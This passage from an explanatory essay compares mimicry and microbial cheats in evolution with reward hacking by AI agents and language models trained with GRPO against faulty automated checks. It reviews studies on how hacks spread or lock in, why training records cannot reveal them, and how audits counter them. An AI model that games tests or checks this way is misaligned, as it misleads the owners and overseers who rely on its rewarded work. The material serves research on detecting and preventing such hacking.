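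Along this second route, a program that started trading heavily should gain in the first round and in later ones, since the others have not learned to punish it. The replicator equation would predict that heavy trading spreads, because it assumes that agents move towards whatever actually pays more. These programs instead follow the payoff estimates in their tables, which are wrong. Q-learning is much simpler than the systems that trading firms could use today, and a newcomer that explored more thoroughly might find the profit that the others had overlooked. Competition would return if the others copied it.

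## Mimics, cheats and warning signals in evolution

Lou and Polk had to infer the number of momentum traders from how share prices moved. Biologists can often count the animals that use a strategy, and with bacteria they can set the number in advance. They have therefore measured D(x) more directly than anyone in finance, although the animals and cells inherit their strategies rather than choosing them.

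### Harmless mimics and poisonous ones

The eastern coral snake of the southeastern United States is highly venomous and has rings of red, black and yellow. The scarlet kingsnake has very similar rings but no venom. Predators that avoid ringed snakes act as a shared evaluator for both species, so the kingsnake is protected without making venom. Biologists call this Batesian mimicry, in which a harmless species (the mimic) looks like a dangerous one (the model).

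Suppose 100 coral snakes live among 1,000 harmless snakes. A share x of the harmless snakes have rings, and the rest are plain brown. D(x) is the survival advantage a harmless snake gets from having rings. At x = 0.05, there are 50 mimics among 150 ringed snakes, so a predator that attacks a ringed snake has a two in three chance of picking a venomous one. At x = 0.5, there are 500 mimics among 600 ringed snakes, and the chance falls to one in six. If eating a harmless snake gives the predator a benefit of 1 and a venomous bite does it 4 units of harm, attacking ringed snakes benefits the predator on average when more than 80% of them are harmless, which is when x is above 0.4. Beyond that share, rings only make a harmless snake easier to find, and brown snakes do better. The exploit is self-correcting, but real predators each learn from only a few encounters, so the protection probably fades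 gradually instead of vanishing at 0.4.

With a more dangerous model, the mimics take over completely, as exploiters do with D = 6 − 4x. If a bite lowers the predator's payoff by 19, attacking is worthwhile only when over 95% of ringed snakes are harmless. Even if all 1,000 harmless snakes have rings, only about 91% of ringed snakes would be, so predators still avoid them. In many species, every individual is a mimic. The review *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms* gives the general condition: mimics and non-mimics coexist only if their average fitness becomes equal before everyone is a mimic.

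In Müllerian mimicry, several poisonous or distasteful species share a warning pattern. Suppose a forest has 10,000 poisonous butterflies, and its birds kill 100 with any given pattern each year before they learn to avoid it. A share x of the butterflies are orange and the rest are blue. At x = 0.1, the 1,000 orange butterflies lose 10% and the 9,000 blue ones about 1.1%. At x = 0.5 both lose 2%, and above that the orange ones are safer. The premium for being orange therefore rises with x, and the tipping share is one half. The butterflies aren't cheating, since they are all poisonous, but an exploit would have the same kind of payoff if an evaluator needed practice with it before rewarding it reliably.

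Learning also takes longer when the signal is rare, because predators encounter it less often (Thompson and Portugal, 2025). Each butterfly's risk therefore depends partly on the number of butterflies, not only on their share. If both colours became ten times as common and the birds still needed 100 victims of each to learn, every butterfly would be safer at the same x.

### Clay snakes and artificial butterflies

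If predators avoid the kingsnake because of the coral snake, the kingsnake's rings should offer no protection where coral snakes are absent. UT Austin's *Snakes faking dangerous colors are protected only in coral snake habitat* (2001) describes how David Pfennig, Karin Pfennig and William Harcombe tested this prediction. According to Scientific American's *Snake Study Supports Survival of the Mimics*, the team put out 1,200 life-size plasticine snakes, some within the coral snake's range and some north of it. The soft clay kept the marks of bites and scratches. Some copies had rings, and the university magazine Endeavors describes two kinds of control. Plain brown copies stood for an ordinary snake, and copies with the coral snake's colours in lengthwise stripes tested whether predators avoid anything bright.

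David Pfennig put attacks on the ringed copies at about 50% in central North Carolina, where there are no coral snakes, and about 6% in southern North Carolina and South Carolina, where there are. This large difference is strong evidence that the signal's value depends on its reliability. But the experiment varied whether coral snakes were present, while x is the share of harmless snakes that copy them. It also compared only two conditions, so it can't give the shape of the curve between them. Later work on the same two species suggested that where coral snakes are rare, selection favours only the best mimics, so predators may become more exacting as the signal becomes less reliable.

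Brower's experiment with caged birds came closer to varying x. The birds ate more of the edible mealworm mimics as the percentage of distasteful models fell. *Frequency-dependent Batesian mimicry maintains colour polymorphism in a sea snake population* (Shine, Brown and Goiran, 2022) followed wild, harmless sea snakes near Noumea in New Caledonia for 18 years. The snakes come in black, banded and intermediate forms. Each form gained more new members in years when it was unusually rare and fewer when it was unusually common, as expected if a form's advantage shrinks as the form becomes more common. But the new members included immigrants as well as newborns, and a steady inflow from nearby bays might also pull the proportions back towards their usual values.

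Biologists long disputed the wider pattern for coral snakes because where mimics live, and how many there are, didn't always fit the theory. Davis Rabosky, Cox and colleagues (2016), in *Coral snakes predict the evolution of mimicry across New World snakes*, combined data on location, colour and ancestry for all snake species in the Americas, and found that the presence of coral snakes predicts the evolution of mimics. This supports mimicry as the explanation for the rings, but is less informative about how fast the benefit declines as mimics multiply.

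The best field evidence for a rising premium comes from Amazonian butterflies. In *Warning signals are under positive frequency-dependent selection in nature* (2016), Chouteau, Arias and Joron placed soft artificial prey in areas where the same warning patterns were more or less common. A pattern's protection rose steadily with its local frequency and then levelled off. Only the most common patterns had reached that level, so predators had only partly learned most of the established ones. A straight line like D = −2 + 10x therefore describes the top end poorly, because an extra butterfly there teaches the birds almost nothing new. Another field experiment, with more than 5,000 artificial butterflies, found that birds attacked patterns foreign to the area significantly more than local ones. A foreign pattern can be as honest a warning as a local one and still fail because no predator there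 has learned it.

### When extra users do both

There is no sharp line between the two kinds of mimicry. A mildly distasteful butterfly that copies a very poisonous one gives birds more practice with the pattern, which helps protect every butterfly that has it. But it also makes eating these butterflies less unpleasant on average, which weakens that protection. Biologists disagree about which effect is larger, and some treat the milder species as a parasite on the better-defended one while others treat it as a partner. D(x) falls if extra users make the signal less reliable to the evaluator and rises if they make it more familiar, and here they do both.

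The effect of mimics also depends on how much the evaluator needs to find out whether a signal is true. *Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry* modelled predators that choose their food sensibly, and found that mimics weaken the signal much less when there is plenty of other prey. A well-fed predator has no reason to test a ringed snake, so the mimics could increase a great deal without any predator discovering that most ringed snakes are harmless.

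Familiarity helps the user only if the evaluator learns something in the user's favour. It protects the orange butterfly because birds learn to avoid it. Camouflaged prey can suffer from familiarity, because a predator that gets used to one kind may become better at spotting it. In an experiment with 15,018 paper moths at 21 sites on six continents, camouflage worked better where other camouflaged prey were rare.

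### Measuring a cheat's advantage with different starting shares

Many bacteria release substances that help all the cells around them. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which infects people's lungs, secretes siderophores, molecules that capture scarce iron in a form the cells can absorb. Making them slows a cell's growth. A mutant that makes none can still use its neighbours' siderophores, and biologists call it a cheat.

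To measure the cheat's premium, a biologist mixes cheats and producers in a known ratio, lets them grow, and counts both again. The replicator equation shows why this works. If dx/dt = x(1 − x)D(x), then dividing both sides by x(1 − x) gives

d/dt ln[x / (1 − x)] = D(x).

The ratio of cheats to producers is x/(1 − x), and its natural logarithm grows at the rate D(x). If cheats go from 10% to 20% of the cells in a day, the ratio rises from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25. The natural logarithm of 2.25 is about 0.81, which is the average premium per day. Each mixture gives the premium only near one share, so tracing the curve requires repeating the experiment from different starting shares.

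Ross-Gillespie, Gardner and colleagues (2007), in *Frequency Dependence and Cooperation*, did this with cheat-to-producer ratios of about 1:1,000, 1:100, 1:10, 1:1 and 100:1. They grew each mixture in six vials of liquid with very little available iron, shaking them for 24 hours so that no cell could keep its siderophores to itself. Then they spread samples on plates and counted the colonies, which are green for producers and white for cheats. They used three pairs of strains, whose cheats had arisen in different ways, to make sure that a result did not come from a quirk of a single mutant.

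In all three pairs, the cheats' advantage was smaller when they started more common. The table gives the slope of the final ratio of cheats to producers plotted against the starting ratio, on logarithmic scales. A slope of 1 would mean that the cheats' advantage was the same at every starting share.

| How the cheat arose | Slope | Effect of a tenfold higher starting ratio on the final ratio | Cheats compared with producers when common |
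|---|---|---|---|
| Ultraviolet light | 0.73 | 5.4 times higher | Less fit |
| Deletion of one gene | 0.93 | 8.5 times higher | About as fit |
| Spontaneous mutation | 0.84 | 6.9 times higher | About as fit |

Only the first pair clearly shows a self-correcting exploit, in which cheats lose ground once they are common. In the other two pairs the premium fell, but Ross-Gillespie and colleagues expect that cheats would eventually take over in a population where groups of cells don't compete much with one another. Bacteria without siderophores are routinely found in the lungs of patients with late-stage cystic fibrosis, typically as populations of a single strain.

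### When the number of cheats makes no difference

In the simplest case, a well-mixed vial, adding cheats reduces the siderophore supply equally for producers and cheats, because producers also use one another's siderophores. The cheats' relative advantage stays the same, so the exploit is neutral, even though it can ruin the whole population. Having fewer producers to exploit therefore does not fully explain why the premium falls as cheats become common.

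Something else must make the losses unequal, and Ross-Gillespie and colleagues identify two possibilities. The first is that producers keep more of what they make, because they live near their own relatives or because the siderophores don't travel far. Let r run from 0, where all cells share equally, to 1, where each benefits only from its own kind. In a version of their model where production halves a cell's growth, the cheats' fitness divided by the producers' is

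2(1 − r)(1 − x) / [r + (1 − r)(1 − x)].

If r = 0 (complete mixing), this equals 2 at every share of cheats below 1. If r = 0.2, it is about 1.57 when 10% of the cells are cheats, 1 at 75% and about 0.57 at 90%, so the population settles at 75% cheats. If r = 1 (complete separation), cheats get no siderophores and their fitness is zero at any share. The share of cheats therefore has an effect only when mixing is partial.

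The experiment tested the second possibility, which works even in a shaken vial. A culture with more producers grows for longer, and cheats gain a little on producers in each round of division. Suppose producers grow at a rate of 1 and cheats at 1.5. The ratio of cheats to producers increases about 20-fold if cheats are rare and growth lasts for 6 units of time, but only about 2.7-fold if cheats are common and growth stops after 2 units. The cheats' growth rate is higher by 0.5 in both cases, but they have less time to benefit from it when they are common.

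The measurements fit this account. Cultures that started with 100 cheats for every producer ended with roughly a tenth of the cell density of those that started with 1 cheat for every 1,000 producers. When Ross-Gillespie and colleagues repeated the experiment with the first pair of strains and stopped it after 6 hours, the slope was 0.97, which they couldn't distinguish from 1. Over 24 hours it was 0.84. Anyone who looked only at the shorter cultures would have concluded that the exploit was neutral.

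Neither mechanism has much effect if cheats differ only slightly from producers. A small difference gives cheats a small advantage, and their share changes that advantage by even less, roughly in proportion to the square of the difference. *Crystal toxins and the volunteer's dilemma in bacteria* adds that the effect of the shared substance must also be nonlinear. In its model, a group of bacteria needs enough toxin to succeed. Groups with many cheats are likely to fall short, so cheats do worse as they become common.

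By 2007, at least 12 studies of seven microbial species had found that cheats do better when rare, though most had not tested why. The cause helps predict whether the cheats' advantage will disappear as they become more common. It can reach zero if it shrinks because producers keep their own output, but may never do so if it shrinks because of shorter growth.

### Genes that favour their own carriers

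Some genes benefit their carriers more as they spread, because carriers treat one another well. In *The Selfish Gene*, Richard Dawkins imagined a gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help anyone else with one. Biologists now use "green beard" for any gene that lets its carriers direct help to other carriers or harm to non-carriers. In *Greenbeards*, Gardner and West (2010) worked out the payoffs for four kinds and found real examples of each. The table uses their formulas for a well-mixed population, with a loss of 1 to the carrier and a gain or loss of 5 to the other individual.

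| What carriers do | Example | D(x) | Tipping share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help only other carriers | Slime mould cells that stick together | 4x | None |
| Help in every encounter, in a way only carriers can use | Bacteria that make plants produce a food only carriers can eat | 5x − 1 | 20% |
| Harm only non-carriers | Fire ant workers that behead queens without the gene | 6x − 1 | About 17% |
| Release a poison in every encounter, to which carriers are immune | Bacterial toxins | 5x − 1 | 20% |

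The first kind has no tipping share because a carrier neither gains nor loses anything until it meets another, and even a small group of carriers does better than its neighbours. The other three kinds lose when they are rare, but they can still get started if carriers live in clusters, because a gene can be common locally and very rare overall. For helpers of the second kind living in large groups with few migrants, Gardner and West calculate that the benefit must exceed (2 + 2M) times what the helper loses, where M is the number of migrants per group per generation. A benefit of five times the loss is therefore enough with one migrant per generation, but not with two.

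Some bacteria burst open to release toxins called colicins. In experiments where the bacteria were well mixed, toxin producers won only above a threshold share of the population, because when rare they released too little toxin to make up for the burden of producing it. Where the bacteria lived in separate colonies, producers could spread even when rare, because the toxin killed neighbouring cells and most of the survivors nearby were the producers' relatives. A single threshold for the whole population can therefore be misleading if its members interact mainly in small groups.

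Wu and Han (2026), in *A gradient green-beard gene in fission yeast*, measured the effects of one of the helping kinds, a gene that makes cells stick together in clumps. Clumping slows the cells' growth in normal conditions but protects them from acid. When carriers and non-carriers were mixed equally, carriers made up more than 80% of the cells in the clumps and less than 20% of those floating free after 36 hours. In a second experiment, which started with about 100 carriers for every non-carrier, the non-carriers' share declined under acid stress and stayed at around 1% without it. This shows that an established population of carriers can resist cheats under stress, but not how a few carriers would fare among many non-carriers.

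Green beards can themselves be cheated. In *The greenbeard effect*, Gardner describes "falsebeards", which have the marker but don't help. Suppose everyone has the marker and helping lowers the helper's fitness by 1. A falsebeard receives as much help as anyone else but avoids that loss. Its premium is neutral because this advantage stays the same however many falsebeards there are, and falsebeards replace the helpers. Teams of programs that recognise one another would face a similar problem if an outsider could copy their sign.

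A green-beard gene also becomes hard to detect once every individual carries it. If it makes carriers help each other, the help looks indiscriminate, and if it makes them harm non-carriers, the harm stops because there are no victims left. Biologists can still observe the fire ants' behaviour only because two copies of the gene are lethal, which keeps non-carriers in the population.

### Limits of the comparison with AI agents

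A kingsnake keeps its rings for life, even if they stop working, and the share of ringed snakes changes only as some snakes leave more offspring than others. An AI agent could abandon an exploit, or adopt one from another agent, within a single task, so evolution is a poor guide to how quickly exploits spread or die out among AI agents. A new inherited trait also starts out rare and has to reach any tipping share by luck, whereas a developer who puts the same model into thousands of agents at once could start an exploit well above that share.

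The bigger difference is that a predator suffers from its own mistakes. It misses a meal if it trusts a false warning signal and may be poisoned if it ignores a true one, so either mistake gives it a reason to change. The poison also works much like an outside check, because a mimic can copy the colours without being poisonous. An automated grader loses nothing when it accepts a wrong answer, and it will accept the same answer again unless someone retrains it on its mistakes. Its owner is harmed but may not notice for a long time. Until then, each of a thousand copies of the exploit can earn as much as the first did, and the correction that limits harmless mimics does not begin.

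## Fixed automated checks, where numbers do not change the payoff

An automated test runs a program on a few inputs and compares the results with the correct ones. If those inputs miss a bug, the buggy program passes, however many other agents submit the same bug. Passing a faulty test, the most familiar kind of reward hack, is therefore neutral, meaning that one agent's pass does not change another's reward.

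Suppose a pass earns 1, a fail earns 0 and effort does not reduce the payoff. If the exploit always passes and honest work passes with probability s, the premium for exploiting is D = 1 − s. On a hard task with s = 0.2 the premium is 0.8, and on an easy one with s = 0.9 it is 0.1. The premium depends on how hard the task is for the agent, but not on x, the share of agents using the exploit.

If an exploit pays more than honest work by the same amount no matter how many agents use it, it spreads to all of them unless something else stops it, such as the test's owner noticing the fault and fixing it.

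Some faulty checks create no exploit. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of automated checks used in training. Programs that compare a final answer with an answer key mostly err by rejecting correct answers, which takes some reward from honest agents without giving any to dishonest ones. Tests of code more often err by accepting wrong answers.

### Training against a fixed check

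Developers use such checks to train language models, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model samples several answers, or rollouts, to the same prompt, and a program gives each a reward of 1 or 0. Here the population is one model's rollouts, and x is the share of them that use the hack. Separate models trained against the same check do not affect each other's rewards, though hacks may still spread between them by copying.

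Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, samples a group of rollouts from one prompt. Each rollout's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO then adjusts the model's parameters to make rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose one rollout in ten is a hack that scores 1 and the other nine score 0. The mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the hack's advantage is (1 − 0.1)/0.3 = 3 and the others' is (0 − 0.1)/0.3 = −0.33. In general, the mean is x and the standard deviation is √(x(1 − x)). *Goldilocks RL* (2026) uses the same formula for any reward of 1 or 0. The gap in advantage between a hack and any other rollout is therefore

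1/√(x(1 − x)).

| Share of hacks, x | Advantage of a hack | Advantage of the others | Gap | Speed of spread (% of maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.9 | −0.1 | 10.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 3.0 | −0.3 | 3.3 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | −3.0 | 3.3 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | −9.9 | 10.1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | – | – | 0 |

The gap in reward is always 1. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the gap in advantage depend on x, but the gap in advantage is at least 2 whenever both kinds of rollout are present, so training always favours the hack.

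The last column of the table comes from a simplified model of GRPO in *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026). The paper models correct answers displacing wrong ones, but the same mathematics applies to any answer that scores 1. In this model, the log odds of the hack grow at a rate of x(1 − x) times the gap, and converting log odds into a share multiplies the rate by x(1 − x) again. The share therefore grows in proportion to [x(1 − x)]^1.5. A rare hack spreads slowly at first despite its large advantage, because few rollouts contain it. Its share takes about 2.7 times as long to grow from 1% to 10% as from 10% to 50%.

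At x = 1, every rollout scores 1, so every advantage is zero and so is the update. Training no longer favours the hack, but it leaves the hack in place. This is not self-correction, in which an exploit loses its advantage as it spreads, because a hack against a fixed check scores the same however many rollouts use it. If the model tries an honest answer and gets it wrong, that rollout receives a large negative advantage and training pushes the model back towards the hack. If the honest answer is right, it scores 1 like the hacks and gains nothing.

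Updates become less common well before x reaches 1. With groups of eight rollouts and x = 0.95, about 66% of groups consist entirely of hacks and contribute nothing. At x = 0.01, about 92% of groups contain no hacks, so training has no hack to reinforce in those groups.

Many developers add a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its original version. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Mroueh (2025) proved that GRPO with such a penalty settles at a higher probability of passing the check than the original model had. As Gupta and Joshi point out, the proof applies to any reward of 1 or 0, so GRPO also amplifies undeserved passes. The penalty may keep a hack from reaching x = 1, but it pulls the model towards its original share of hacks, which need not be zero.

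### Hacks that took over and hacks that did not

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this kind of lock-in. They trained small language models to add and subtract decimals, using a correct checker with known errors added. One version also accepted answers that were close. By about step 50 of 500, it accepted nearly all of the models' wrong answers. Almost every rollout then scored 1, and the models stopped improving before they reached the accuracy of models trained with the correct checker.

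Two other versions of the checker, which accepted any answer containing a particular word, did more damage. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracy of 64.3% with the first word and 0.6% with the second, compared with 85.6% with the correct checker. The models had learned the habits that went with each word. The first word usually came before careful working, while the second came with a way of answering that got the sums wrong.

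Starting frequency also mattered in further runs with other phrases. Phrases that went with wrong answers took over if they started common but became rarer if they started rare, even though the checker rewarded every use. A constant premium should have made both common and rare phrases spread. This may be because the models learned honest arithmetic too quickly. With the correct checker, their accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%, which would reduce D = 1 − s from 0.8 to 0.1 and leave little advantage for a hack that starts slowly.

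Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found that exploits did not spread during training with a real set of tests. Zhang trained three small models with GRPO on 250 programming tasks, using the original tests, about three per task. Control runs used a separate set of about 105 tests per task. In the main model, 14.5% of rewarded programs failed the larger set in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last quarter, a difference that chance could explain. The rate was also flat in one of the other models and fell in the third. Doubling training to 800 steps didn't raise it either. The weaker tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward, but on new tasks the main model did only 0.2 points worse than its control.

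These wrongly accepted programs were mostly ordinary mistakes that the untrained models already made, and Zhang found no sign of a trick that a model could repeat from task to task. About half of the main model's wrongly accepted programs contained real bugs, and many of the rest failed the larger test set only because of faulty tests in that set. When a group contained both correct and wrongly accepted programs, both kinds earned the same reward, 1 more than a failed attempt, so GRPO did not favor either.

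Zhang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so larger ones might still learn to exploit the same tests. The faults were easy to locate before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from each untrained model and ran both sets of tests on them. The tasks with the most wrongly accepted programs in these samples were largely the ones where training later rewarded the most wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80 in the main model.

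### How training can reinforce a neutral exploit

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies how the mix of correct answers and hacks changes when a fixed check accepts both. It tracks q, the share of accepted answers that are hacks, whereas the share x also counts rejected answers. The average reward depends only on the share of answers the check accepts, so a model that gives 40% correct answers and 10% hacks gets the same average reward as one that gives 10% correct answers and 40% hacks.

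Under the replicator equation, q would stay constant, because both groups earn 1. But all of a model's answers depend on the same parameters, so an update that makes one answer more likely also changes the others. Let G stand for the correct answers, H for the hacks and N for the rejected answers. For each group, let s be the direction in which a change to the parameters raises the logarithm of that group's probability fastest. Moya and colleagues proved that q grows exactly when

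(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q|s_H − s_G|² > 0.

They call the second term "hack bias". Each accepted rollout shifts the parameters to make similar answers more likely, and hacks contribute a share q of those shifts. The term is never negative, and it grows with q as long as the directions of the shifts stay the same. More hacks therefore push the model more strongly towards hacking, even though each hack earns no more reward than before.

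The first term, "leakage", can be positive or negative. It is positive if the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers. That could happen if some habit is stronger in correct answers than in rejected ones, and stronger still in hacks. Negative leakage works against the hacks and can outweigh the hack bias while q is small.

There is then a tipping share, above which hacks gain on correct answers. In one simulation, leakage started at −1 and |s_H − s_G|² at 4, which put the tipping share at q = 25%. When q started at 10%, reward and correctness rose together. When it started at 50%, reward rose while correctness fell throughout. When it started at 30%, correctness rose at first because the model gave fewer rejected answers, then fell as hacks replaced correct answers.

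The tipping share also depends on the rejected answers. Moya and colleagues started q at 30% in each case and changed only the features of the rejected answers, which set the initial leakage. Correctness began to fall early when the initial leakage was +1, later when it was −1, and not at all when it was −3. Counting hacks is therefore not enough to predict whether they will spread.

The simplest example has one correct answer, one hack and one rejected answer, each with its own parameter. The hack gains on the correct answer exactly when the hack is already more common. The more common answer appears in more samples, so training raises its probability more often. Rad and colleagues found the same effect among several correct answers, where the one that starts most common eventually displaces the others. They also showed that the effect depends on how training updates the model. If each update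 is penalized for moving away from the current model, small updates follow the replicator equation, and answers with equal rewards stay in the same ratio to one another.

A fixed check gives a hack the same reward however many agents use it, and the reinforcement comes from the training. By contrast, when a group's own votes determine the reward, extra hacks raise it.

The growth result shows whether q is rising or falling only at the model's current parameters. The directions s change during training, and the tipping share changes with them, so a hack that is spreading now may stop spreading later. The proof also assumes exact, continuous updates on the average reward, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Gupta and Joshi still list a theory of exploitable errors under GRPO as an open problem.

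### Why the training record is not enough

A developer who watches such a run sees the reward rising. Moya and colleagues proved that even a complete record of the prompts, answers, rewards and parameters can't guarantee that the developer will detect hacks. Two worlds could have the same check, with every answer it accepts being correct in one and some being hacks in the other. If training starts from the same model with the same random choices, it produces the same answers, rewards and updates in both. An alarm based only on the record must therefore go off in both or in neither, so it will be wrong in one of them.

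Knowing that hacks exist doesn't help much. Two more possible worlds can also share the same record, even though the correct answers in one are the hacks in the other. A change to training that reduces hacks in the first world would then reduce correct answers in the second. So no method that uses only the record, however long it is, can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers.

These proofs rule out guarantees, but a monitor can still be useful. A reviewer who knows programming can often see that an accepted program is wrong, because that knowledge is an outside check that rules out one of the two worlds.

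### Audits as a correction to training

In the method Moya and colleagues propose, an auditor checks whether some of the accepted answers are correct. The method uses the hacks the auditor finds to estimate which change to the parameters would make hacks more likely, and adds a step in the opposite direction to each training update. Before adding this step, it removes the part that would affect the overall acceptance rate, so any probability the step takes from hacks must go to correct answers. If the auditor checks a random quarter of the accepted answers, each hack found counts four times to account for hacks among the unchecked answers.

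They tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, using a task of rewriting digits according to rules. The check covered only part of the final answer. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mixture of correct answers, hacks and rejected answers. The table shows results on test prompts after 20 rounds, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Accepted | Correct | Hacks |
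|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, all accepted answers audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO, half audited | 99.1% | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| GRPO, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Judged by reward alone, the second row is as good as any of the audited runs. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with about 293 for auditing all of them, and correctness was only two points lower. Removing the part of the step that affects acceptance mainly made learning faster. Without that change, full auditing ended at 98.4% correct.

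The test favoured audits in some ways. The auditor never made a mistake, and the task was simple enough for a tiny model to learn almost perfectly in 20 rounds. Hacks also outnumbered correct answers from the start, so the experiment shows GRPO amplifying a common hack and audits reversing that, but it does not show what happens to a rare hack.

Egashira and colleagues instead tried replacing the faulty checker with the correct one on some steps. Doing this on one step in ten was enough to get stalled runs learning again, but preventing a collapse took one step in two. Most of the models kept the behavior that the faulty checker rewarded and combined it with correct work. They might well have gone back to wrong answers if the correct checker had been removed.

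An audit can also carry a penalty. If the owner audits a quarter of all answers and the agent receives a penalty of 4 for each hack caught, the expected loss of 1 per hack is enough to eliminate an exploit with D = 0.8. This holds only if the number of audits grows in proportion to the number of answers.

### Does every finite check lead to hacking?

No check can measure everything its owner cares about. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that this is enough to make reward hacking inevitable. They assume that quality has several dimensions, that the check covers only some of them, and that the agent responds to the check and has limited effort. Their proof adapts a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom about workers whose employers can measure only some of their tasks. The agent is rewarded for effort on covered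 dimensions, while effort on uncovered ones matters to it only to the extent that it shares the owner's goals. It therefore puts less effort into the uncovered dimensions than the owner would like.

Suppose an owner values accuracy and clarity equally, but the check measures only accuracy. The agent gives accuracy a weight of 1 and clarity a weight of 0.5, and quality on each dimension is the square root of the effort spent on it. The agent then spends 80% of its effort on accuracy and 20% on clarity, but the owner would want an even split. The owner loses about 5% of the value an even split would have produced. Wang and Huang count any such shortfall as reward hacking. Their definition is much broader than earning a reward without doing the work, and an agent could meet it while making an honest effort on both dimensions.

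The word "equilibrium" can also mislead, because the model has a single agent choosing its best division of effort. Wang and Huang leave the case of many agents to future work. The model has no share x, so it can't show whether an exploit spreads, stops or has a tipping share.

The proof also needs more than a finite evaluation, because it assumes that every uncovered dimension has zero weight in the score. A single number can depend on many dimensions. If a judge weighed accuracy and clarity exactly as the owner does and combined them into one mark, the agent would divide its effort between them as the owner wants. Wang and Huang answer a similar objection by saying that a single score lets the agent improve in only one direction, but that does no harm if the direction is right. Real scores rarely get the weights exactly right, so some distortion is likely, but it comes from the wrong weights,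 not from the evaluation being finite.

The assumption of a fixed budget also matters, because it means effort spent on one dimension must come from another. If rewards make an agent work longer, the uncovered dimensions need not lose anything. Work on the covered dimensions may also benefit the uncovered ones, and Wang and Huang accept that this would reduce the distortion.

They also argue that hacking becomes more severe without limit as agents get more tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, and owners probably can't add tests for how the tools work together at the same rate, so coverage may well decline. But the owner's loss doesn't have to grow. If the earlier example had 101 equally valuable dimensions and the check still covered only one, the agent would spend about 4% of its effort on that dimension instead of the ideal 1%. The owner would lose only about 0.5% of the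 achievable value, a tenth of the loss with two dimensions.

A check can also influence more dimensions than it measures at one time. If the owner tosses a coin after the work is finished to decide whether to measure accuracy or clarity, the agent's expected reward depends equally on both, and it divides its effort evenly again. Random audits have the same effect, as long as the agent can't predict what the auditor will examine.

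## Rankings, tournaments and fixed prizes

When an evaluator rewards agents for beating one another, as in a tournament with only one first place, whatever one agent gains must come from the rest. An automated test doesn't have this limit, because it can pass every program it receives. GRPO, a training method, also grades agents relative to one another, by comparing each rollout with the others in its group. An exploit in a contest usually earns less reward as more agents use it, unless the entrants can help one another.

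### A shared pool

Suppose an owner pays out a pool of 100. Agents who use an exploit split it equally, and the rest get nothing. Using the exploit takes effort worth 5, so each of n users earns 100/n − 5. One agent alone earns 95, ten earn 5 each, and twenty earn nothing. If a 21st joined, every user would lose about 0.24, so the exploit stops spreading at 20.

This exploit is self-correcting, but that doesn't help the owner, who pays 100 for no useful work whether one agent exploits the pool or twenty do. A lone exploiter spends 5 on effort and keeps 95, while twenty spend 100 between them and keep nothing. The exploit stops spreading only when the exploiters' combined costs equal the whole pool.

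The waste stays the same if the exploit becomes cheaper. At a cost of 2, it attracts 50 users, who again spend 100 in total. Adding an expected fine of 5 to the original cost would limit it to ten users. They would spend 50 on effort and pay 50 in fines, so the owner would recover half the pool.

The limit is a fixed 20 agents, so it is 20% of a population of 100 but only 2% of a population of 1,000. If there are only 15 agents, all of them exploit the pool and each still earns about 1.7.

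A contest with a single prize of 100 works in much the same way. Ten equally good honest agents each have a 10% chance of winning, so each expects 10. Suppose an exploit costs 5 and beats any honest entry, with the winner drawn at random if several agents use it. The first agent to exploit raises its expected payoff from 10 to 95. Once all ten exploit, each expects only 5. All are worse off than at the start, but none can gain by stopping alone, because an agent that returned to honest work would expect nothing.

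### The race for speed in stock trading

Stock exchanges create a prize of this kind many times a day. When the price of a futures contract on the S&P 500 index changes in Chicago, funds that track the index should change price too, but other traders' offers at the old price remain open for an instant. The fastest firm takes those offers, a practice traders call latency arbitrage. It requires no private research, because many firms see the price change at almost the same time.

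Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, estimated that the trade between S&P 500 futures and a fund that tracks the index was worth about $75 million a year. The typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011, but its profitability stayed about the same. Firms paid a great deal to save milliseconds, and Romero (2015), in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, mentions a private link built in 2010 that cost $300 million.

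Competition shortened each opportunity but did not remove the profit, because exchanges process orders one at a time, in order of arrival. Even if every firm has the same equipment and reacts at the same moment, one order is still processed first, and the firm that sent it collects the whole gain. Its trade closes that price gap, but the next price change opens another. If N firms are equally fast, each can expect 1/N of the prize, as in the pool of 100.

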